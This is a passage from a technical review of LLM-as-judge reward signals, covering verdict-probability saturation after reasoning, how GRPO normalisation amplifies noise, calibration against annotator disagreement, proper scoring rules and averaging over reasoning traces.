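Clamping doesn't recover any lost information about a pair, though. Labels of 0.97 and 0.9999 both become 0.60, so a saturated judge with clamped labels is still giving hard labels, just moved closer to 0.5. The team benefited from training a reward model on many pairs. If 70% of the traces for similar pairs favour one kind of response, the clamped labels average 0.54, and the reward model can learn a small gap from them. A developer who uses the judge's reading directly as a reward has no reward model to average the labels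 in this way.

The evidence for clamping is weak by current standards. Bai and colleagues compare the label types only qualitatively and don't report scores for each version. Their two judges also differed in more than whether they reasoned first, since the direct judge was a pre-trained model while the reasoning judge had already been trained with RLHF to be helpful. In the final results, the policy trained with the reasoning judge seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained with the direct judge.

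### How much spread reasoning removes

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the effect more systematically. Their judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically for judging. Each judge rated single responses from 1 to 9, rated two responses in the same prompt, and chose the better of two. In each format, it either answered directly or wrote a short explanation first, using greedy decoding.

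The team tested how often the judges identified the better response in the 2,985 pairs of RewardBench and in 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which all the human judges agreed. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations. A tie counted as half a correct answer. For every combination, they compared the judge's most likely verdict with the mean of its verdict distribution. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

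Reasoning narrowed the distribution every time the team measured it. The table shows the average standard deviation on RewardBench, with the verdict options rescaled between 0 and 1.

| Judge | Format | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rating one response | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o | Rating both responses | 0.042 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4o | Choosing the better | 0.002 | 0.065 |
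| Llama-3.1-8B | Rating one response | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rating both responses | 0.054 | 0.106 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choosing the better | 0.215 | 0.318 |

The rows for choosing the better response are easiest to convert back into probabilities. If every pair had the average spread, GPT-4o would give its preferred response a probability of about 0.999996 with reasoning and 0.996 without, compared with 0.95 and 0.89 for Llama. Reasoning removes some of the spread for Llama, the small judge, and nearly all of it for GPT-4o, which had little to begin with. Saturation depends heavily on the judge, so a developer should measure it before assuming that a reasoning judge's probabilities are useless.

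The spread lost when the judge reasons first contained information about quality. When two responses had the same most likely rating, the expected rating picked the better one about 70% of the time without reasoning. With reasoning, it did so only 64% of the time for GPT-4o and 60% for Llama, where chance is 50%.

Reasoning first often lowered accuracy as well. When the judges gave ratings and the team used the mean, answering directly was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. But when choosing between two responses, the small judges were less accurate without the reasoning trace. The next table gives the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench, again using the mean.

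| Judge | Rating one response, with reasoning | Without | Choosing the better, with reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 74.2 | 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 | 48.8 |

Averaged over the four judges, removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of single-response ratings by 6.5 points when the score was the mean of the rating distribution, but by only 1.4 points when it was the most likely rating. If the only problem had been bad short explanations, accuracy should have risen by a similar amount with both methods. The difference of about 5 points suggests that most of the lost accuracy came from the narrower distribution. The loss appeared even in RewardBench's reasoning category, which covers maths and code. Llama scored 70.2% there with reasoning and 81.9%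 without.

Choosing between two responses is harder for a small judge, and the team argues that reasoning through the comparison helps it more than the lost spread in its verdict probabilities hurts. The largest effect was for Prometheus on MT-Bench, where accuracy fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without reasoning, well below chance. Rating both responses in one prompt avoided most of this drop, perhaps because giving two ratings already involves a little reasoning.

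Forcing a direct answer can itself cause errors. The small judges in the direct condition had to give a verdict at a fixed position, whether or not they would have started with one. Villuri and colleagues found that three Qwen3 judges didn't start with a verdict in 12 to 49% of pairs. When the researchers forced an answer on such pairs, swapping the order of the responses flipped the verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could generate text first. But forcing an answer changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of their ten conditions, so it probably doesn't explain a drop as large as Prometheus's.

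Reasoning can also make a judge better at picking winners while making its probabilities less accurate. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o chose the better response in 87.3% of pairs with reasoning and 85.9% without. Wang, Zhang and Choi also compared its predicted preferences with the average human judgment of each pair, including pairs on which people disagreed. The mean squared error was 0.136 with reasoning and 0.101 without. The reasoning judge would therefore be better here for choosing the best of several candidates, but it might be worse for GRPO, which also uses the margins.

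Saturation also makes position bias harder to correct. If a judge gives a response a probability of 0.95 in one position and 0.27 in the other, the average is 0.61, which still shows a preference for that response. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the average is 0.50 whatever the judge's underlying preference. With reasoning, averaging the distributions from the two orders before choosing a verdict raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 88.1% to 88.4%, far less than it helped Llama. GPT-4o may have had fewer disagreements to resolve, though its gain without reasoning was larger, from 89.3% to 90.3%. Severe position bias was also more common with reasoning.

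These experiments used one prompt per format, short explanations and judges with no special training to reason about preferences (only Prometheus had been trained as a judge at all), so they don't show that reasoning makes judges less accurate in general. Mahan and colleagues, who trained their judges, found that the reasoning version generalised better. The loss of spread seems the result most likely to carry over, because it follows from how language models generate text.

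### Saturation in a trained pointwise judge

*RRC* (Wang et al., 2026) found similar saturation in a pointwise judge trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 40,000 human preference labels with written feedback. The judge reasoned about one response and then gave it a quality label, such as 1, 2 or 3. Its score was the probability of the token for a positive label.

| Probability of the positive label | Share of responses |
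|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 42.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 11.7% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 46.0% |

If the scores were spread evenly, 80% would lie in the middle range. The team says they cluster at the ends because the reasoning trace often determines the final token.

Extreme scores alone don't prove that the judge has stopped separating better from worse responses. If 42% of the responses were plainly bad and 46% plainly good, a well-calibrated judge would produce a similar table. The team also doesn't report the distribution for the same judge without reasoning, so we can't separate the effect of the reasoning trace from that of training on fixed labels, which also rewards confidence. Still, together with the drop in spread that Wang, Zhang and Choi measured within the same judges, the extreme scores make the trace a plausible main cause.

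The table does show that GRPO would have little variation in scores to learn from. In a group of eight scores drawn independently from this distribution, fewer than one on average would lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and 37% of such groups would have none in that range. Responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the true share of groups with none is probably higher.

### What GRPO does with saturated rewards

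Suppose a judge compares each of four responses with a reference, and all four traces end in the response's favour. The rewards might be 0.9990, 0.9985, 0.9992 and 0.9988. Their mean is 0.998875 and their standard deviation is about 0.00026. Dividing by such a small number gives these advantages:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9990 | 0.48 |
| Second | 0.9985 | −1.45 |
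| Third | 0.9992 | 1.26 |
| Fourth | 0.9988 | −0.29 |

As with other near-ties, GRPO pushes the policy towards the third response and away from the second at full strength, even though all four won and the remaining differences may only reflect how firmly worded each trace's conclusion was. Errors from random variation in wording would tend to cancel over many prompts, but if traces ended more firmly for responses with, say, a confident tone, the policy would steadily learn to sound confident.

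Converting the four rewards to log-odds doesn't help here. They become 6.91, 6.50, 7.13 and 6.72, with advantages of 0.39, −1.36, 1.36 and −0.39. The rewards are further apart, but their differences are still noise, which GRPO still scales up into full-sized advantages.

In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the sign of the difference between the rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Rewards of 0.9990 and 0.9985 produce advantages of 1 and −1, the same advantages as rewards of 0.9 and 0.1.

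*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that the division does the most harm when noise varies more than quality within a group. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting squared error in the policy's update. For a given amount of noise, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so reducing the variance to a tenth raises the bound tenfold.

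If the developer drops the division, as in the variant that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls Dr. GRPO, the advantages of the four responses shrink to between −0.0004 and 0.0003, and the policy learns almost nothing from the prompt. That is better than learning from noise, but it wastes the four judgments. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, dropping the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses, but the rewards came from a scalar reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the change would help with a saturated judge.

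In the other common case, some traces in the group end in a win and others in a loss. The rewards are close to 0.999 or 0.001, and the differences within each cluster are too small to matter, so GRPO in effect receives only a win or a loss for each response. If five out of eight responses win, each winner gets an advantage of about 0.77, whether its win was narrow or overwhelming, and each loser gets about −1.29.

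The next table applies this to four invented responses. The left-hand columns use each response's average over traces, and the other columns use single readings of 0.99 or 0.01.

| Response | Average over traces | Advantage | Most likely readings | Advantage | Another possible set | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.01 | −1.00 |
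| Third | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 0.30 | −1.48 | 0.01 | −1.73 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

With the most likely set of readings, GRPO reinforces the third response as strongly as the first, although the third is below the group's average. The other set, which would occur about 10% of the time, is worse. In that set, the second response loses to the reference and the third wins, so GRPO pushes both in the wrong direction.

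The policy would still tend to improve, because over many groups the first response would win more often than the third. Reinforcement learning on maths problems commonly uses rewards of 0 and 1 and works well, but those rewards reflect whether the answer is correct. Here the reward partly depends on which trace the judge happened to write, so the policy needs more samples to learn the same thing.

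A weak reference makes the problem worse because more groups are unanimous. If each response wins in 95% of traces, all eight responses win in 66% of groups, and GRPO's training signal in those groups comes only from the tiny differences between the responses' probabilities.

Clamping, which helped in *Constitutional AI*, would solve only part of this problem. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, the rewards 0.9990, 0.9985, 0.9992 and 0.9988 would all become 0.6, so every advantage would be zero and the noise would disappear. In a group with both wins and losses, clamping would turn 0.99 into 0.6 and 0.01 into 0.4, but GRPO's normalisation would leave the advantages unchanged.

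## Does the judge's confidence match human preference?

If a judge avoids saturation and gives response A a verdict probability of 0.7, that probability is a good reward only if it reflects something about the responses. Wang and colleagues warn that verdict probabilities also reflect the judge's confidence, which may not match human preference and may just be noise. Whether confidence matches human preference depends on what "confidence" means.

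### Four meanings of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to any of four quantities. Two are the verdict probability and the margin. The other two depend on annotators. The chance of matching the majority is how often the judge's verdict agrees with most annotators over many pairs, and the annotator share is the fraction of annotators who prefer one response to the other.

The share of annotators who prefer an answer is easy to confuse with the margin by which they prefer it. If two answers are identical except for a typo in B, nearly every annotator will prefer A, but the margin is tiny. If a user asks for a wedding toast and gets a sentimental one and a funny one, annotators may split evenly even though each has a strong favourite. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent either case because it calculates the share from the margin.

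The verdict probability and the annotator share can also differ without the judge making any mistakes. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan et al., 2025) gives the example of an item on which annotators split 60/40. A model that is 100% confident in the majority label is right about that label, so its calibration error is zero. But a developer who reads that confidence as the annotator share would conclude that all the annotators agreed. The table compares this model with a judge that reports the true share.

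| Judge's probability for the majority's choice | Error against the majority label | Error against the annotator share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each judge is perfectly calibrated by one standard and badly calibrated by the other. Calling a judge "well calibrated" therefore means little without saying whether its probabilities match majority labels or the share of annotators who chose each label. Baan and colleagues argued in 2022 against using standard calibration metrics at all when annotators disagree. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites their argument to support comparing whole distributions.

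### How often annotators disagree

The distinction matters because annotators often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the judgments were ties or slight preferences. By this measure, annotators diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

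Many of these disagreements resemble the wedding toasts. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The most common cause the team found in a sample of diverging pairs was disagreement over how long or detailed the answer should be, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Most of the disagreement thus came from differences in taste or unclear requests, and more careful annotators wouldn't remove it.

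Reward models largely fail to reflect disagreement among annotators. The team trained scalar models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on held-out pairs. One learned to predict a single helpfulness rating for each response, which combined the annotators' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by 1.57 on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses. The difference on the disputed pairs should have been close to zero. In the team's tests, LLM judges also consistently picked a winner where people disagreed.

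### Why right-or-wrong training favours certainty

The way developers train judges contributes to this. A common method gives the judge a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, the label comes from one annotator chosen at random, and the judge outputs "A" with probability $q$. The judge is right if both choose A or both choose B, so its expected reward is

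$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

If 60% of annotators prefer response A, the judge's expected reward is highest when $q$, its probability of outputting "A", is 1. Always outputting "A" earns 0.60 on average, while outputting it 60% of the time, to match the annotators, earns 0.52. When a share $p^*$ of annotators prefer A, the expected reward rises with $q$ at a rate of $2p^* - 1$, so even a 51% majority rewards certainty, though only slightly. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, the expected reward is $q$, and the incentive to be certain is the same for a 51% majority as for a unanimous one.

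Rewards of 1 and −1 have the same effect. The reward depends only on the verdict, so expressing doubt does not increase the judge's reward.

A proper scoring rule fixes this by scoring a stated probability in such a way that the true probability earns the most on average. With the Brier score, the judge states a probability $p$ that A is better and receives

$$R = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

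$$1 - (p - p^*)^2 - p^*(1-p^*)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the judge, so the best choice is $p = p^*$, or 0.6 in the example. Another proper scoring rule is the log score, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the annotator's choice. The table shows the expected rewards for a 60% share. The log score in the last row limits probabilities to 0.999, because a wrong answer given with complete certainty would otherwise receive a reward of negative infinity.

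| Probability of A | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.76 | −0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.72 | −0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −2.76 |

The average Brier reward changes little near its peak. If 60% of annotators prefer a response, stating 0.5 instead of 0.6 lowers the judge's reward by only 0.01 on average, while the reward for stating 0.6 is either 0.84 or 0.64 depending on which annotator supplied the label. The judge therefore needs many labels to learn such small differences.

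Training a judge to predict the label as its next token, without a reasoning trace, already uses the log score. The best probability for a verdict is the share of annotators who chose it if the labels come from individual annotators, but 1 for the majority verdict if they are majority labels. A proper scoring rule can make the share the best answer, but the model still has to recognise from the text which pairs divide people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry models on every annotator's label, which also amounts to using the log score, and these models still failed to separate disputed pairs from agreed ones.

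GRPO can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. Suppose it trains a judge on a pair where 60% of annotators prefer one response, and the judge outputs a probability of 0.8 for that preference in one sample and 0.6 in another. Both samples are scored against the same annotator's label, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of their rewards.

| Stated probability of A | Brier score if the label is A | Brier score if the label is B | Average score | Average advantage |
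|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 | −0.2 |

The more accurate statement of confidence has the higher average score but the lower average advantage. The Brier score penalises overconfidence on average because an overconfident statement loses more when the label is B than it gains when the label is A. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large, and since the label is A more often, the update favours the more confident statement. The same happens in larger groups, because every sample for a pair still shares one label. Dr. GRPO avoids this by leaving out the division.

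### Confidence predicts which verdicts are right

Despite this pressure, a judge's confidence does contain information. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model output a verdict immediately, before any reasoning, and measured its confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of the two verdict tokens:

$$c(x) = \left| \log P(\text{A} \mid x) - \log P(\text{B} \mid x) \right|$$

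On Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a collection of preference pairs covering chat, safety, maths and code, the judge's accuracy rose sharply with its confidence. Wrong verdicts clustered at low confidence, while correct ones extended much further into the high range. Separate datasets for code and maths showed the same pattern.

CAMEL, a trained judge, uses its confidence to determine whether to reason. It first outputs a verdict and computes its confidence in it. If the confidence is at least 5, it stops. Otherwise, it writes a short reflection comparing the responses and then gives a final verdict, which may differ from the first.

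| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reflects | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| Reflects when confidence is below 5 | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Always reflects | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

Reflecting only when unsure achieved about 70% of the average gain from always reflecting. The version that never reflects generates one token per verdict, while a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge used for comparison averaged about 900 tokens on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench. With the threshold at 5, CAMEL was more accurate than that judge on both benchmarks and generated far fewer tokens.

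A confidence of 5 means odds of about 148 to 1, or a verdict probability of 0.993. CAMEL therefore reflects even when it gives one response a probability of 0.99, and reflection helps on many such pairs. If that probability were accurate, there would be almost nothing to correct. The confidence is useful for ranking verdicts by reliability, but the probability is too high. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) likewise describes LLM judges as often overconfident.

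CAMEL's first verdicts became less confident during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the judge learned to be more conservative. The right-or-wrong reward also didn't directly encourage certainty in the first verdict, which may have contributed. They supplied that verdict themselves, using "A" in one copy of each training example and "B" in another, and rewarded only the reflection and the final verdict.

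These results concern the chance that a verdict is right. Confidence probably also tracks the margin in quality to some extent, since large differences are usually easier to see, and this may be why verdict probabilities work as rewards at all. But when a correct and a wrong solution to a hard maths problem look equally convincing, the judge's confidence is low even though the margin is large.

A judge can also report its confidence in words. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked GPT-5 which of two stories was closer to a third and how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators 81% of the time overall and 92.8% of the time when it reported a 5. The test had only 100 examples, each with two annotators, who agreed on 86. On the other 14, any verdict matches exactly one annotator, so no judge could have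 exceeded 93% overall. GPT-5 also did worst on the kinds of comparison where the annotators disagreed most.

### Thresholds that guarantee agreement

If confidence ranks verdicts well, a developer can guarantee a minimum rate of agreement with human labels by accepting only verdicts above a confidence threshold. In a method Jung and colleagues published in 2025, the developer collects pairs with human labels and starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999. The developer counts how often the judge disagrees with the humans on pairs where its confidence exceeds the threshold, and computes an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. The developer then lowers the threshold step by step for as long as the bound stays below the target disagreement rate.

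For example, if the judge disagrees with the human label on 4 of 100 pairs above some confidence threshold, the true disagreement rate is below about 9% with 95% confidence. A developer who wants at least 90% agreement can accept that threshold and try a lower one.

The method assumes that the judge agrees with people more often when it is more confident. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tested this with GPT-4 as the judge and found that agreement didn't always rise with confidence. This was the case whether they measured confidence by GPT-4's predicted probabilities or by averaging its predictions over several simulated annotators, each represented in the prompt by a few example judgments. A single dip in agreement at the highest confidence levels can make the method stop before it accepts any verdicts, even if the judge's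 less confident verdicts are reliable.

Their solution is to train a small neural network to estimate confidence. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities for one response under many sets of example judgments. Training penalises the network unless it gives higher confidence, by a set margin, to pairs on which the judge agrees with humans than to pairs on which it disagrees. The team reports that this ranked verdicts more accurately and met the target agreement rate more often. The method takes a lot of computation, though. With five simulated annotators and three example judgments each, the judge has to run 35 times per pair.

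These guarantees are better suited to evaluation than to reinforcement learning. They hold only for pairs like those in the labelled set, but a policy's responses change as it trains. GRPO also needs a reward for every response it uses, including those the judge is unsure about. And annotators may have split 60/40 on a pair even when the judge's verdict passes a 90% threshold, because the threshold applies to agreement with the label.

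### Confidence does not measure disagreement

Ni and colleagues tested whether language models can predict how much annotators disagree. They used five datasets: one on hate speech, three on emotions in online comments, and one, HelpSteer2, on preferences between chatbot responses. They compared models trained on human feedback with models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code. The two models in each comparison shared a base model, and sizes ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

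One set of tests used only items on which between a third and a half of annotators disagreed with the majority. On these items, the models trained on checkable answers matched the annotators' split more closely than their counterparts did in only 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. Forcing these models to reason for longer rarely helped.

Step-by-step reasoning helped the models trained on human feedback predict the annotator shares on divided items more accurately in 70% of comparisons. The table shows the average HelpSteer2 results for prompts without examples. The error is the average distance from the annotator share, and the correlation is between the predicted and actual amounts of disagreement.

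| Model | Error on divided pairs | Correlation on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human feedback, no reasoning | 0.272 | 0.143 |
| Trained on human feedback, with reasoning | 0.202 | 0.177 |
| Trained on checkable answers | 0.240 | 0.136 |

Even the best of these results is poor. Since every share in the divided set lies between one third and two thirds, always guessing 50% would give an error of at most 0.17. That guess would do badly on pairs where annotators agree, so a useful model has to recognise which pairs are divisive. The low correlations show that these models mostly couldn't. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better, although increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label much more consistently than predictions of the shares on divided items.

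In a small sample of closely read cases, the models trained on checkable answers usually assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. The models trained on human feedback more often considered how people with different backgrounds might react. This fits the effect of right-or-wrong rewards, which favour settling on one answer. But the two kinds of model differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

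The way researchers asked for the prediction also affected its accuracy. In one version, the model gave the percentage of annotators who would choose a label. In the other, it picked the most likely label ten times, and the researchers used the frequency of its answers as the predicted share. On divided items, the percentage it gave directly was closer to the true share in 98.3% of comparisons. The frequencies were better at predicting the majority label, which makes sense because a model that correctly predicts a 60/40 split should pick the majority label all ten times. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that work on other annotation tasks has found that model answers only partly reproduce human disagreement, and that some models do this better than others.

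Asking a model how confident it is in its answer is different from asking how many people would agree. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) studied the first, using factual and academic questions with known answers. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know."

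Kumaran measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. For four models that didn't reason first, confidence ratings in words scored between 0.53 and 0.65, while probabilities read from the answer tokens scored between 0.62 and 0.80. The ratings were clearly better than the token probabilities at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer. After Kumaran removed what the ratings shared with the token probabilities, the remainder still predicted that decision but was almost useless for predicting correctness.

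If judges behave the same way, a reported confidence of 95% may mostly indicate that the judge would repeat its verdict. This needs testing on judges, because the experiments didn't involve comparing responses and GPT-5's ratings were more useful in the story comparisons. Still, the results suggest using token probabilities where possible to estimate whether a verdict is right, provided the judge answers directly and the probabilities haven't been pushed close to 0 or 1 by a reasoning trace.

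### Training a judge to state the annotator share

Right-or-wrong training rewards certainty, so the alternative is to train the judge to predict the share of annotators who prefer each response. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes judges trained to write the probability that response B is better, with or without a reasoning trace. Because the answer is a number such as 0.6, a judge that reasons first can conclude that about 60% of annotators would prefer B instead of having to pick a winner.

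The study compared two ways of training the judge, each using 50,000 annotations. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learned to reproduce the average of ten annotations for each of 5,000 pairs. In reinforcement learning, it trained on 50,000 pairs with one annotation each, and its reward was either the Brier score or the log score. An output without a readable probability received the lowest possible reward.

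The annotations came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from people. For each annotation, the team gave the model a random persona, such as a safety advocate, a champion of concise writing or an everyday user, and asked it to choose a response. The target was the share of these simulated annotators who chose a given response. They may disagree less than real annotators, or about different things.

The table shows results on 1,000 other pairs, each with ten simulated annotations. The first error for each model is the mean squared difference from the annotator share. The second is the calibration error, which is the average gap between the judge's confidence and how often it picked the majority's choice.

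| Method | Gemma-2-9B: share error | Calibration error | Qwen-2.5-7B: share error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, untrained | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| Stated probability after reasoning, untrained | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.157 | 0.169 |
| Verdict probability, untrained | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Verdict probability with adjusted temperature | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
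| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
| Reinforcement learning, log score | 0.093 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.147 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier score | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Training with the Brier score gave the lowest share error for both models and made the judges less sensitive to response order. The trained Qwen judge reached the same verdict in both orders for 90% of pairs, up from 50%. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage over supervised fine-tuning to the larger variety of pairs, which seems to have mattered more than a precise share for each. They think the log score did worse because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training unstable.

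The calibration errors are less informative, because the team computed them against majority labels. Even a judge that predicted every share perfectly would have a calibration error. On pairs with a 60/40 split, its confidence would be 0.6 but it would always pick the majority's choice, which counts as a gap of 0.4. This may be why the Brier-trained Gemma judge looks no better calibrated than the untrained one that reasons first, even though it predicts shares much more accurately.

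Adjusting the judge's temperature also works well and doesn't require retraining. A temperature fitted to a small set of labelled pairs makes an overconfident judge less confident without changing its verdicts. Compared with unadjusted verdict probabilities, this alone achieved about 81% of the Brier-trained judge's reduction in share error for Gemma and 68% for Qwen, so much of the original error was general overconfidence. But a single temperature adjusts every pair by the same rule, so it can't separate a divisive pair from a clear one if the judge gave both the same verdict probability.

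The best judge was still far from accurate. Its mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28 in the share. Ten annotations give only a rough estimate of the true share, but even after subtracting the most error this could add, the typical error is about 0.23. The judge could easily state 0.8 for a pair with a 60/40 split. The team trained with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and this may have contributed to the remaining error.

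Tests on human data were more limited. On a set of 1,000 comparisons, each labeled by three people, the Brier-trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This again tests whether the judge picks the response most annotators preferred, not whether its confidence matches the share who preferred it. Across 900 prompts, the fine-tuned judges also came closer than the untrained ones to the overall rate at which people preferred one model to another, but errors on individual pairs can cancel out in such an average.

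Even a perfect prediction of the share of people who prefer one response would not show how much better they think it is. An even split can mean that two responses are equally good or that each has strong supporters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by training scalar models to predict a distribution of rewards for each response, with a wide distribution for responses that divide people. These models were better than standard ones at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, improving the score that Kumaran used (where 0.50 is chance) by 0.16. GRPO still needs one number per response, so a developer has to decide whether a response that some people love and others hate should get as high a reward as one that everyone finds acceptable.

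## Can averaging over reasoning traces, or dropping the reasoning, repair the score?

Averaging several judgments of the same comparison can produce graded scores even when the judge reasons first. Its reasoning traces sometimes lead to different verdicts, and the average reflects how often each verdict occurs. The alternative is to skip the reasoning, so that no trace settles the verdict before the judge generates the verdict token.

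### Averaging over traces

To average, the developer samples $K$ traces $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the same prompt $s$, reads the verdict probability after each one, and takes the mean:

$$\hat P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{A} \mid s, z_k)$$

A simpler version is the vote share, the fraction of traces that end in "A". For a saturated judge, the vote share is nearly equal to the mean probability. If six of eight traces give "A" a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.01, the mean is 0.745 and the vote share is 0.75. The vote share doesn't require token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

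A single reading from the judge that favours A in 70% of its traces has a standard deviation of 0.45. The standard error of a mean over $K$ independent traces is $0.45/\sqrt{K}$, or about 0.16 for 8 traces and 0.08 for 32. Halving the error takes four times as many traces. The table shows the effect for two responses, one that beats the reference in 70% of traces and one that beats it in 60%. In the remaining cases they tie.

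| Traces per response | Standard error (70/30 judge) | Better response scores higher | Worse response scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 28% | 18% |
| 8 | 0.16 | 57% | 25% |
| 32 | 0.08 | 76% | 16% |

Averaging over eight traces breaks most of the ties, but many of them in favor of the worse response. Even with 32 traces, the worse response scores higher about one time in six.

Sampling noise accounts for less of the variance when the responses in a group differ more. Suppose four responses beat the reference in 85%, 70%, 55% and 30% of traces. With one trace each, about 78% of the expected variance in their rewards is sampling noise. The share falls to 31% with 8 traces and 10% with 32. GRPO divides by the standard deviation whether it comes from noise or from real differences between responses, so the noise share determines how much of each update reflects the judge's actual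 preferences.

A majority vote loses this benefit because it keeps only the most common verdict. Winning 5 of 8 votes and winning all 8 both count as a win, although the vote shares are 0.63 and 1. Adding traces widens the loss, because a response that wins 70% of traces wins a majority vote over 9 traces 90% of the time, and over 33 traces about 99% of the time. In the group of four, the first three responses would all get a reward of 1. Majority voting is fine for picking a winner, but as a reward for GRPO it restores the saturation that the extra traces could have removed.

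### What averaging can't recover

Averaging captures only how much the judge's own traces disagree, so if they all agree, the score stays saturated no matter how many traces the judge generates. A small sample can also be unanimous by chance. If eight traces all favour A, up to 31% of the judge's traces could still favour B (at 95% confidence). If 32 all favour A, the upper limit falls to 9%.

When every response in a group wins in all its traces, the vote share is safer than the mean probability. The vote shares are all 1, so the advantages are zero. The mean probabilities would still differ slightly, and GRPO would magnify those differences.

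Averaging also doesn't remove errors that appear in every trace, such as position bias. Position bias can be remedied by putting the sampled response in slot A for half the traces and in slot B for the other half, and eight traces take the same compute either way.

The result also depends on the sampling temperature, since a higher temperature makes traces diverge more. A vote share of 0.7 therefore describes a particular judge at a particular setting, and there is no reason to expect 70% of annotators to agree with the verdict.

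### Gains from averaging in 2024 and 2025

Zhang and colleagues trained a judge to check maths solutions by answering "Yes" or "No". By default, they averaged the probability of "Yes" over 32 traces, which they call majority voting although it is a mean. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, averaging as few as two traces selected better solutions than using a single greedy trace, for all three sizes of judge they trained.

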